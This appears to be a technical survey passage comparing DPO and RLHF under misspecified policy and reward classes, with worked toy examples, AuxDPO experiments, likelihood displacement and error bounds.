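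Because of the rescaling, subtracting the features of $a_3$ from all three responses changes nothing. The exponents then become $t$, $-t$ and 0, with $t=\tfrac12\theta^\top(\psi(a_1)-\psi(a_2))$. However many weights $\theta$ contains, the policy has only one degree of freedom:

$$\pi_t(a_1)=\frac{e^{t}}{Z},\qquad \pi_t(a_2)=\frac{e^{-t}}{Z},\qquad \pi_t(a_3)=\frac{1}{Z},\qquad Z=1+e^{t}+e^{-t}.$$

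In the canteen example, let $a_1$ now be the hot dish, $a_2$ the mild one and $a_3$ the medium one, which nobody likes. This time the manager can rate each dish separately, so the reward class contains the true reward, but the menu still has to follow spiciness. The optimal policy would serve hot and mild equally often and medium rarely. No value of $t$ achieves this, because $\pi_t(a_1)\,\pi_t(a_2)=\pi_t(a_3)^2$, so if one good dish is more likely than the medium dish, the other must be less likely than the medium dish.

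**DPO.** The implicit rewards are $\beta t$, $-\beta t$ and 0, up to a constant. People are indifferent between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and they prefer either to $a_3$ with probability $\sigma(r)$. Adding up the expected loss over the three pairs gives

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(2\beta t)+\log\sigma(-2\beta t)\big]-\big[\log\sigma(\beta t)+\log\sigma(-\beta t)\big].$$

The term $\log\sigma(\beta t)$ has weight $\sigma(r)$ in the comparison of $a_1$ with $a_3$ and weight $1-\sigma(r)$ in the comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. These weights add up to one, so the reward $r$ drops out. Each bracket is largest at $t=0$, so the loss is smallest there. DPO therefore returns the uniform reference policy whatever the values of $r$ and $\beta$, and that policy serves the bad dish a third of the time even if customers detest it.

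**RLHF.** For small $t$, the probability of the bad response is about $\tfrac13-\tfrac19t^2$ and the KL divergence is about $\tfrac13t^2$. The regularised value is therefore

$$V(\pi_t)\approx\frac{2r}{3}+\frac{(r-3\beta)\,t^2}{9}.$$

If $\beta$ is below $r/3$, the value rises as $t$ moves away from zero in either direction, so the uniform policy is no longer the best. RLHF then favours one of the two good responses, and either choice is equally good. The expansion covers only small $t$, but the full formula gives the same threshold. Any other maximum must satisfy

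$$\frac{\sinh t}{t\,(2+\cosh t)}=\frac{\beta}{r},$$

and the left side falls steadily from $1/3$ to zero as $t$ grows from zero. At or above $\beta=r/3$, RLHF stays at the reference policy too and the gap vanishes.

Shi and colleagues describe RLHF in this example only in the limits of very small and very large $\beta$. The figures below come from putting $r=1$ and four values of $\beta$ into the formula for $V$.

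| $\beta$ | Bad response under RLHF | $V$ of DPO | $V$ of RLHF | $V$ of best unrestricted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.667 | 0.890 | 0.959 |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.667 | 0.782 | 0.920 |
| 0.3 | 8.0% | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.884 |
| 0.4 | 33.3% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.854 |

At $\beta=0.1$, RLHF recovers about three-quarters of the value that DPO loses. The remaining shortfall of 0.07 is almost exactly $\beta\log 2$, the loss from giving up one of two equally good responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes concentrating on one peak while ignoring others as typical of the divergence that reinforcement learning minimises. A policy that does this scores well here, though users who want varied responses might be dissatisfied.

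Gopalan and colleagues object that the example relies on a "degenerate and symmetric" reward function. The symmetry explains why DPO leaves the policy unchanged, but RLHF still does better without it. Suppose the hot dish is worth 1.2 instead of 1, with $\beta=0.1$. The DPO policy now shifts towards the hot dish but still serves the medium one 26% of the time, for a value of 0.85. The RLHF policy serves the hot dish almost always and reaches 1.09, close to the best value of 1.10 for an unrestricted policy.

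The gap can also be small. In the two-token example, the best available policy follows A with 1 three-quarters of the time, and RLHF finds it. DPO's policy follows A with 1 about 69% of the time, which lowers the value only from 0.347 to 0.342. If the policy class excludes the optimum, we therefore know that DPO may lose some value, but not how much.

### Scoring well and predicting well

RLHF selects the available policy with the highest value. DPO selects the available policy whose implicit rewards best predict the comparisons. If the optimal policy is available, it wins on both counts. Otherwise the two criteria can favour different policies, as the three-response example shows at $r=1$ and $\beta=0.1$:

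| | True probability | Predicted by DPO's policy | Predicted by RLHF's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ beats $a_3$ | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| $a_2$ beats $a_3$ | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| $a_1$ beats $a_2$ | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Average loss | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The RLHF policy predicts preferences poorly because its implicit rewards wrongly rank $a_2$ below $a_3$. This error barely affects the policy's performance, since it almost never produces either response. The DPO loss penalises the error in full because the comparisons come from the reference policy, which produces all three responses equally often.

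Hu, He and Wipf (2024) had already proved in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that a constraint on the policy can break the equivalence. They consider prompts with two responses each, equally likely under the reference policy, and set $\beta=1$. RLHF with the true reward then minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, while DPO minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$. The KL divergence is not symmetric, so the two objectives can have different minimisers when the policy class does not contain $\pi^*$.

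The kitchen that must serve the same menu every day is an example. Suppose half of all days are cold, and customers prefer soup to salad 99% of the time on cold days and 30% of the time on hot days. The kitchen must serve soup with the same probability $q$ every day. The policy's implicit rewards then predict that customers prefer soup with probability $q$, so DPO sets $q$ to the average of the two rates, 64.5%. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward for soup is 4.6 higher than for salad on cold days and 0.85 lower on hot days, which averages to 1.87 higher. RLHF uses this average difference and sets $q$ to $\sigma(1.87)$, or 87%. If the less popular dish on each day has a reward of zero, the regularised values are 1.75 for RLHF and 1.59 for DPO.

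DPO does worse here because choice probabilities near 100% barely rise even when the reward difference grows substantially. If the cold-day preference rose from 99% to 99.9%, soup's reward lead on those days would grow by 2.3 points, but DPO's average would hardly change. The best compromise between prompts depends on the size of the reward difference on each, and averaging the choice rates loses most of that information when a preference is nearly unanimous.

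Ji and colleagues extend the comparison of divergences to many responses. They call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ the reverse divergence. It is small as long as everything the policy produces is likely under $\pi^*$, even if the policy leaves out some good responses. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, heavily penalises leaving any of them out. A limited policy trained to minimise the forward divergence may therefore cover two separate peaks by putting much of its probability between them, where the canteen's medium dish lies.

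Their theorem applies to a generalised DPO that compares many responses at once and takes its target probabilities from a reward model. As the number of responses grows without limit, its gradient approaches that of the forward divergence. Ordinary DPO, which compares two responses at a time, also tends to spread probability too widely, but it matches the forward divergence less closely. In the version of the canteen where the hot dish is worth 1.2, minimising the forward divergence would serve the medium dish 17% of the time, while DPO serves it 26% of the time.

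Ji and colleagues also compared the two directions of the divergence by training a language model of 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, summaries from their reverse-divergence method beat the reference model's 88.5% of the time, while those from the generalised DPO did so 70% of the time. PPO won only 77% of the time, although it has the same target as the reverse-divergence method. Much of the gap between the first two methods may therefore come from how easily each loss can be optimised, and not only from which policy it favours.

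*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) draws a similar distinction for methods that do not assume the sigmoid of the Bradley–Terry model. When the policy class excludes the optimal policy, training selects the policy that best fits the preferences, which may not be the one closest to the optimum. Even if the class contains a policy very near the optimum, training is not guaranteed to end near it unless a further condition ensures that such a policy also fits the preferences almost as well as possible.

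### What the guarantee for RLHF requires

The guarantee assumes that the first stage learns the true reward perfectly, but a finite dataset leaves errors even when the reward is realizable. If every learned score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, up to a constant per prompt, then replacing the true reward with the learned one changes no policy's value by more than $\varepsilon$. RLHF therefore ends at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best available value. In the three-response example with $\beta=0.1$, RLHF is certain to beat DPO's uniform policy if no score is off by more than 0.11, but larger errors could reverse the order.

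The second assumption is that reinforcement learning finds the best policy in the class, and the three-response example shows how this could fail. At the uniform policy, the slope of $V$ is zero because moving towards either good response has the same effect on $V$. An algorithm that followed the exact gradient from the reference policy would never leave it, and RLHF would return the same policy as DPO. In practice, random variation in the sampled responses would push the policy to one side, and the gradient would then move it further in that direction. With a reward of 1.2 for the hot dish, the slope at the start is already positive.

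The training procedure can also limit the policy. Hu and colleagues count early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) as constraints, along with the network's capacity. In a simulation with three responses, they added the same penalty on the size of the policy's probabilities to both methods. The two policies were nearly identical without the penalty and grew further apart as it was strengthened. Shi and colleagues' proposition covers such limits only if both methods choose from the same set of policies. If both methods are stopped early, they follow different gradients and may reach different sets of policies, so RLHF's guarantee does not carry over to that case.

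Collecting better comparisons does not always help DPO either. Shi and colleagues found an environment in which online DPO ends at the same inferior policy.

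## How DPO approximates a reward it cannot represent

When no available policy can express the true reward, DPO returns the one whose implicit rewards best predict the comparisons. That policy has to get some pairs wrong to get others right, and pairs that appear more often in the data carry more weight. Gopalan and colleagues show that the result can therefore depend on how often labellers compared each pair. Some comparison frequencies leave the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

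### A projection weighted by pair counts

Suppose labellers compare responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$ a total of $n_{x,y,y'}$ times, and prefer $y$ with true probability $p$. If a policy's implicit rewards predict the probability $q$, the average loss on this pair equals a fixed amount, due to the labellers' own inconsistency, plus the KL divergence between the two probabilities:

$$d(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

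Training can reduce only the divergence. Adding up the pairs gives the first proposition of Gopalan and colleagues:

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{F}_\Pi}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;d\Big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big).$$

The first argument of $d$ is the true preference probability, and the second is the probability predicted by the implicit reward $r$. The minimum is over the implicit reward class $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$.

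Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the implicit reward class. In a space with one axis for every combination of prompt and response, each reward function is a point, and the implicit reward class is a surface with at most as many dimensions as the network has weights. If the true reward lies on this surface, DPO finds it regardless of how often each pair of responses was compared, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. Otherwise, DPO picks the nearest point on the surface. Which point is nearest depends on the comparison counts, so two datasets that record the same human preferences can produce different policies.

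Two-stage RLHF avoids this problem when its reward class contains the true reward, because the reward model can then fit all the pairs at once.

### Opposite policies from the same preferences

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $(e^{\theta},e^{-\theta},1)$. The reference policy has $\theta=0$, so it gives each response probability $1/3$. The responses correspond, in order, to the hot, mild and medium dishes in the canteen example, but customers now like the mild dish best.

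Subtracting 1 from every reward changes no preference and gives the values 1, 2 and 0, so the reference policy has an expected reward of 1. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Customers prefer both $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $a_3$, but the policy can rank one of them above $a_3$ only by ranking the other below it. Comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_3$ raise $\theta$, which favours $a_1$, while comparisons of the other two pairs lower it, which favours the best response, $a_2$.

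The table shows two DPO policies from simulations by Gopalan and colleagues that used the same preferences but different counts. The RLHF row and the regularised values come from the formula for $V$ with $\beta=1$, the setting that reproduces their DPO figures.

| Policy | Comparisons of 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 | $\theta$ | Probabilities of $a_1,a_2,a_3$ | Expected reward | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
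| Reference | none | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DPO, unequal counts | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| RLHF with the true reward | any | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

With equal counts, DPO moves the policy in the right direction, but not as far as RLHF does. With unequal counts, it makes the best response the least likely of the three and lowers the expected reward by a tenth. This is worse than in the earlier example with two equally good responses, where DPO only failed to improve on the reference policy.

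The paper does not calculate where the direction flips, but the slope of the DPO loss at $\theta=0$ gives the answer. Divided by $\beta$, the slope is

$$2n_{12}\big(\tfrac12-\sigma(-1)\big)+n_{23}\big(\sigma(2)-\tfrac12\big)-n_{13}\big(\sigma(1)-\tfrac12\big)\approx 0.462\,n_{12}+0.381\,n_{23}-0.231\,n_{13}.$$

The loss is convex in $\theta$, so the minimising $\theta$ has the opposite sign to this slope. When the first two pairs have the same count $n$, the slope changes sign at $n_{13}=(0.843/0.231)\,n\approx3.65\,n$. DPO therefore moves the policy in the wrong direction once comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_3$ make up more than about 65% of the data. This threshold does not depend on $\beta$, which changes only how far the policy moves. Any positive $\theta$ also lowers the expected reward, which is $1+(e^{-\theta}-1)/(1+e^\theta+e^{-\theta})$.

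Balancing the counts does not always help. Suppose the reference policy instead has $\theta=2$, which gives $a_1$ a probability of 87%, $a_2$ 2% and $a_3$ 12%. Equal counts with $\beta=1$ again reduce $\theta$ by 0.43, but most of the probability that $a_1$ loses now goes to the worst response, $a_3$, and the expected reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. If both responses in each pair come from this reference policy, 87% of the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. DPO then raises $\theta$, and the expected reward increases to 0.93, although the same mix of pairs would mislead DPO from the uniform starting point.

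### What RLHF does near the reference policy

To see what DPO is missing, Gopalan and colleagues study RLHF when $\beta$ is large and the policy can move only a short distance. Let $\theta_0$ be the reference policy's weights, and let $g(x,y)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ at $\theta_0$. This vector shows how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of $y$. Close to the reference policy, the regularised value is approximately

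$$V(\pi_\theta)\approx V(\pi_{\text{ref}})+(\theta-\theta_0)^\top b-\frac{\beta}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top M(\theta-\theta_0),\qquad b=\mathbb{E}[g\,r^*],\quad M=\mathbb{E}[g\,g^\top].$$

Both averages are over prompts and the reference policy's responses. The vector $b$ is the gradient of the expected reward, and $M$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a change in the weights changes the policy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

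$$\theta_{\text{RLHF}}\approx\theta_0+\frac{1}{\beta}M^{-1}b.$$

This is a natural-gradient step. An ordinary gradient step would follow $b$ alone. Multiplying by $M^{-1}$ means that the size of a step is measured by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than how much it changes the weights.

In the three-response example with the uniform reference policy, $g$ equals 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses, so $b=(1-2)/3=-1/3$, $M=2/3$ and $\theta_{\text{RLHF}}\approx-1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=10$ the approximation gives −0.050, close to the exact optimum of −0.053. At $\beta=1$ it gives −0.5, half the exact value.

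The reward affects this step only through $b$, which has one entry per weight, while a reward function has one value for every prompt and response. Many reward functions therefore lead to the same step. Two of them do so whenever their difference $\delta$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[g\,\delta]=0$, and Gopalan and colleagues group such rewards into equivalence classes. In the example with $\beta=1$, the true reward splits into two parts:

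$$(1,\,2,\,0)=\big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,0\big)+\big(\tfrac32,\,\tfrac32,\,0\big).$$

The first part is the implicit reward of the policy with $\theta=-\tfrac12$, up to a constant. The second part raises the rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$ together. Near the reference policy, any gain in probability for one of these responses is a loss for the other, so the second part does not affect the policy RLHF learns, at this level of approximation. It does affect DPO's fit, because DPO has to predict that customers prefer both $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $a_3$. The size of this effect depends on the counts.

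The local formulas also show that, near the reference policy, the conflict disappears if reward differences are small and both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. Small differences keep the sigmoid almost straight, so the DPO loss is close to a least-squares fit. When the responses come from the reference policy, the solution of that fit is exactly the natural-gradient step. The sigmoid's curvature explains why equal counts gave −0.43 in the table instead of −0.5. The condition on where responses come from may fail in practice, because many preference datasets contain responses from models other than the one in training.

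### Adding the missing directions to DPO

Gopalan and colleagues use this analysis to design AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the implicit reward. Each comparison $i$ has two adjustable numbers, $\delta_i^w$ for the winner and $\delta_i^l$ for the loser, and training fits them together with the policy:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_i^w)-\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_i^l)+\delta_i^w-\delta_i^l\Big)+\lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\delta_i^w g_i^w+\delta_i^l g_i^l\big)\Big\|^2.$$

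The first term is the DPO loss with the auxiliary variables added to the implicit rewards. Without the second term, these variables alone could fit every label, and the policy would learn nothing. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, pushes them towards the directions that RLHF ignores, where $\mathbb{E}[g\,\delta]=0$.

In the three-response example, the auxiliary variables can take the values $(\tfrac32,\tfrac32,0)$. The combined reward then fits every pair exactly, so the counts no longer matter. AuxDPO reached $\theta=-0.50$ in both simulations, with an expected reward of 1.20. Its regularised value of 1.12 is higher than DPO's with either set of counts but lower than RLHF's 1.15. The proof that AuxDPO finds the RLHF policy holds only for large $\beta$, and $\beta=1$ is too small here.

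Large language models make it harder to meet the theory's requirement that many values of $\delta$ satisfy the constraint. Gopalan and colleagues cannot store the gradients of a whole dataset for a large model, so they apply the penalty to one batch at a time. A batch of four comparisons has eight auxiliary variables and eight gradient vectors, each with about eight billion entries. These vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, in which case only $\delta=0$ satisfies the constraint exactly and AuxDPO becomes DPO. The implementation avoids this with a soft penalty and a small bonus that keeps the variables away from zero. This may work well, but the proof does not cover it.

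AuxDPO needs no reward model and no sampling during training, but it uses much more memory than DPO. For a model with eight billion parameters, AuxDPO used 82 GiB on each of six GPUs and about 55 GiB on two others. DPO used 29 GiB on each of the six and about 22 GiB on the other two.

### AuxDPO on language models

Gopalan and colleagues tested three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, on two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with good and bad responses, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. The researchers turned each exam question into a comparison by pairing the correct answer with a wrong one. In one setting, they trained and tested the models on the same benchmark, split 80/20. In the other, they trained the models on UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset, and tested them on the benchmarks.

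The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting model, first for DPO and then for AuxDPO. Accuracy here is how often the model scored the better response higher than the worse one.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, same benchmark | MMLU-Pro, transfer | RewardBench 2, same benchmark | RewardBench 2, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 / 63.3 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 56.0 / 66.7 | 14.3 / 32.4 |
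| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.6 / 45.8 | 6.3 / 12.5 | 77.2 / 86.4 | 14.1 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.1 / 61.8 | 11.3 / 22.2 | 55.1 / 65.3 | −8.2 / 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, usually by a wider margin in the transfer setting. The other baselines were IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP, which adds a term to keep the preferred response's probability high. IPO beat AuxDPO once, in the smaller Llama's transfer to MMLU-Pro.

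In a second test, Llama 3.1 8B generated its own answers to the MMLU-Pro questions. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, the figure was 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. These scores are better evidence of useful behaviour than the ranking scores, although exam questions with one right answer cover only a small part of what people want from a model.

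Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of each network they trained, from small add-on matrices in the last layer up to every weight. If DPO falls short because its policy class is limited, AuxDPO should help most when few weights can change, and they report a significant advantage in those settings. But AuxDPO also gained a lot when every weight was trainable, as in the table, so it may help partly for another reason, for example because the auxiliary variables absorb noise in the labels.

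AuxDPO improved on DPO in the language-model experiments, but none of them included two-stage RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO comes close to the method it is designed to imitate. There is also reason for some caution about early results for DPO variants, because *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison in which none of 20 variants outperformed plain DPO after a statistical correction for running many tests.

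### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also fail in a way that does not depend on a limited policy class. During training, the probability of the preferred response often falls along with that of the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss.

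The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Both can shrink without raising the loss while other responses gain probability, as in the earlier example with an uncompared response C. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In the three-response example with unequal counts, by contrast, DPO moves the ratio itself the wrong way, making $a_1$ more likely and $a_2$ less likely although people prefer $a_2$. This reversal occurs at the exact minimum of the loss, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, so it does not depend on the optimisation algorithm. DPOP's extra term for preferred responses did not prevent it in Gopalan and colleagues' simulation. DPOP also moved towards $a_1$, though less far than DPO.

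Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur without a large dataset or long responses. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers, so the difficulty of fitting many examples at once could not be the cause. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and much of that probability moved to "Yes".

A network's last layer stores a vector for each token. A DPO step changes each token's score in proportion to the dot product between its vector and the difference vector, which is the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, agreement and emphasis, with "Yes" at $(1,0)$, "No" at $(-1,0)$ and "Never" at $(-2,1)$. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference vector is $(1,-1)$, and the step changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" in the proportions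 1, −1 and −3. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the network's hidden states, the vectors it computes before choosing each token. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is $\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$. On subsets of UltraFeedback, training on higher-scoring pairs reduced the preferred responses' probability more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

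The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. They had each model generate two responses to each prompt, and marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

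DPO would have little room for such shifts if every pair of responses were compared an unlimited number of times, but real datasets usually contain only two responses per prompt. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss would be the same if the KL penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, the best policy gives every compared response at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

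Pipano and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. When a preferred summary's probability fell in the first pass through the data, it kept falling in each of the next three passes 99.6% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model beat the starting model 51.8% of the time after one pass but only 34.7% after four. They then replaced the KL penalty with one that is lowest when a response keeps its reference probability. The model trained with this penalty still won 51.0% of the time after four passes, so the change prevented the decline but hardly improved on the starting model.

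Another remedy is to add a supervised training term on the preferred responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that this largely suppressed the fall in their probability. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a supervised term also prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate more.

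## When the reward model class is too small

Suppose the policy class contains the optimal policy ($\pi^*\in\Pi$) but the reward class does not contain the true reward ($r^*\notin\mathcal{F}$). Under exact optimisation, DPO returns the optimal policy, while RLHF may return a worse one.

### Why DPO finds the optimal policy

DPO still finds $\pi^*$ here because it never uses $\mathcal{F}$. The argument is the same as when both classes contain the truth, and it requires only that $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$ and that the comparisons cover every response.

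No policy of any kind has a higher regularised value than $\pi^*$, so RLHF can at best equal DPO:

$$V(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\;\le\;V(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\;=\;V(\pi^*).$$

This is the first half of Shi and colleagues' fifth proposition. The second half is that RLHF does strictly worse in some environments. The derivation of DPO also gives the size of the loss:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

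The loss is zero only if RLHF ends exactly at $\pi^*$. That cannot happen if $\Pi$ also contains the optimal policy for the learned reward, because two rewards share an optimal policy only if their difference depends on the prompt alone. If $\Pi$ does not contain that policy, RLHF might still reach $\pi^*$. For example, if $\Pi$ contained only $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^*$, a rough reward model could be accurate enough for RLHF to select $\pi^*$.

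### The three dishes with a limited rating formula

Shi and colleagues prove the strict gap with the same three responses, but they now restrict the reward model instead of the policy. In the canteen example, the manager can now serve any menu but has to rate dishes with the spiciness formula. Customers again value the hot and mild dishes at 1 and the medium dish at 0.

Up to a constant, the formula gives the hot, mild and medium dishes rewards of $s$, $-s$ and 0. Fitting $s$ is the same problem as fitting $\beta t$ in DPO when the menu had to follow spiciness, and the best fit is again zero. The learned reward is therefore constant. Only the KL penalty distinguishes between policies in the second stage, so RLHF returns the reference policy at every $\beta$. DPO has no such restriction, and at $\beta=0.1$ its policy serves the medium dish about 0.002% of the time.

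The table compares the regularised values at $\beta=0.1$ for each place where the restriction can apply.

| What has to follow spiciness | $V$ of RLHF | $V$ of DPO | $V$ of best unrestricted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The menu only | 0.890 | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| The rating formula only | 0.667 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Both | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.959 |

When only the menu was restricted, the gap between the methods vanished once $\beta$ reached a third of the reward. Here the gap shrinks to 0.097 at $\beta=1$ and continues to shrink as $\beta$ grows, but it never reaches zero because the optimal policy always favours the two good dishes at least slightly.

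Part of the symmetry between the first two rows holds in general. If the policy class contains the optimal policy for every reward in $\mathcal{F}$, RLHF produces the same policy as DPO restricted to those optimal policies. RLHF therefore has the same weaknesses as DPO with a small policy class, including sensitivity to how often labellers compare each pair.

RLHF can do worse than the reference policy when the reward model class is too small, as Gopalan and colleagues' example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 shows. Suppose the reward model can only give scores of the form $(\theta,-\theta,0)$, the policy is unrestricted and $\beta=1$. With their unequal comparison counts, the reward model learns $\theta=0.40$ and rates the best response lowest. RLHF's expected reward is 0.90, below the reference policy's 1.00, while DPO reaches 1.58 whatever the counts. The earlier guarantee that RLHF cannot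 lower the expected reward does not apply here because it requires the reward model to have learned the true reward.

### The best-fitting reward may not give the best policy

Some of RLHF's loss in the canteen comes from how it chooses among the available ratings. Suppose the manager rated the hot dish at 1, the mild dish at $-1$ and the medium dish at 0. This rating is wrong about the mild dish and predicts customers' choices worse than the constant rating. But a policy trained on it would almost always serve the hot dish, for a regularised value of 0.890. Maximum likelihood selects the constant rating, which gives 0.667. About three-quarters of the shortfall from 0.959 is therefore due to the fitting criterion, and the rest is due to the formula.

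Shi and colleagues analyse this mismatch for policy classes that can express the optimal policy of every available reward. If $\pi_\phi$ is the optimal policy for the learned reward $r_\phi$, its true value on a single prompt is

$$V(\pi_\phi)=\beta\log Z_\phi+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[r^*(y)-r_\phi(y)\big],$$

where $Z_\phi$ is the partition function for $r_\phi$. The gradient of this value matches that of a least-squares fit to the true reward differences, with both responses drawn from $\pi_\phi$. Ordinary reward modelling instead fits probabilities on pairs from the reference policy, so, like DPO with a restricted menu, it gives full weight to errors on responses that the final policy rarely produces. Developers cannot compute the better objective directly, because it contains the true reward.

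### Information lost in the reward model

A more general argument for DPO comes from information theory. Let $P$ stand for people's preferences, $C$ for the comparisons and $R$ for a reward model computed from those comparisons alone. The data processing inequality implies that

$$I(P;\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\;\le\;I(P;R)\;\le\;I(P;C),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A reward model cannot contain more information about preferences than the comparisons do, and it may contain less. As Swamy and colleagues point out, generating new responses during reinforcement learning does not make up the loss, because the labels for them come from the same reward model.

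In the canteen, the comparisons show how much customers dislike the medium dish, but the learned rating is the same whether they mildly prefer the other two dishes or detest the medium one. That information is therefore lost before policy training starts.

However, the inequality does not rank the two methods. It also applies to DPO, which computes its policy from the comparisons, so $I(P;\pi_{\text{DPO}})\le I(P;C)$. When the menu had to follow spiciness, DPO lost the information about the medium dish, while the reward model kept it. DPO performs better in the present case because its policy class can express the right answer, which is an extra assumption.

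The inequality also does not show which method learns more easily from a limited dataset. Swamy and colleagues compare this to Sudoku, where filling in extra squares makes a puzzle easier but adds no information, because the original clues already determine the solution. Their preferred explanation for RLHF's success in practice is that a reward can be simpler than its optimal policy and so easier to learn from the same comparisons. RLHF may then gain more from the easier task than it loses by going through a reward model.

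The inequality also assumes that both methods use the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues note that developers often train the strongest reward models on a wider range of data than DPO datasets contain. Such a reward model can hold information that the DPO dataset lacks.

### Bounds on the extra error

Nika and colleagues bound the cost of a limited reward class for rewards that are linear in a fixed list of features and policies that are log-linear. Let $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ be the reward mismatch, meaning the largest error that the closest available reward makes on any response. For the unregularised gap $G$, they state that with high probability

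$$G(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\le D(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})+S_{\text{RLHF}}+2\epsilon_{\text{app}},$$

$$G(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\le D(\pi_{\text{DPO}})+S_{\text{DPO}}+\min\big\{2\epsilon_{\text{app}},\;c\,\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big\}.$$

As before, $D$ is the difference between the unregularised and regularised gaps. The terms $S$ are sampling errors that shrink as the number of comparisons grows with $\beta$ fixed, $c$ is a constant, and $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the log-linear policy that best approximates $\pi^*$. The mismatch counts twice because the learned reward can overrate the chosen policy by $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ and underrate the best one by the same amount.

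More data does not reduce RLHF's extra term. DPO's extra term contains $\beta$, and Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO's gap can keep shrinking if developers tune $\beta$ to the size of the dataset. They suggest setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ comparisons, provided that the KL divergence in the bound stays bounded.

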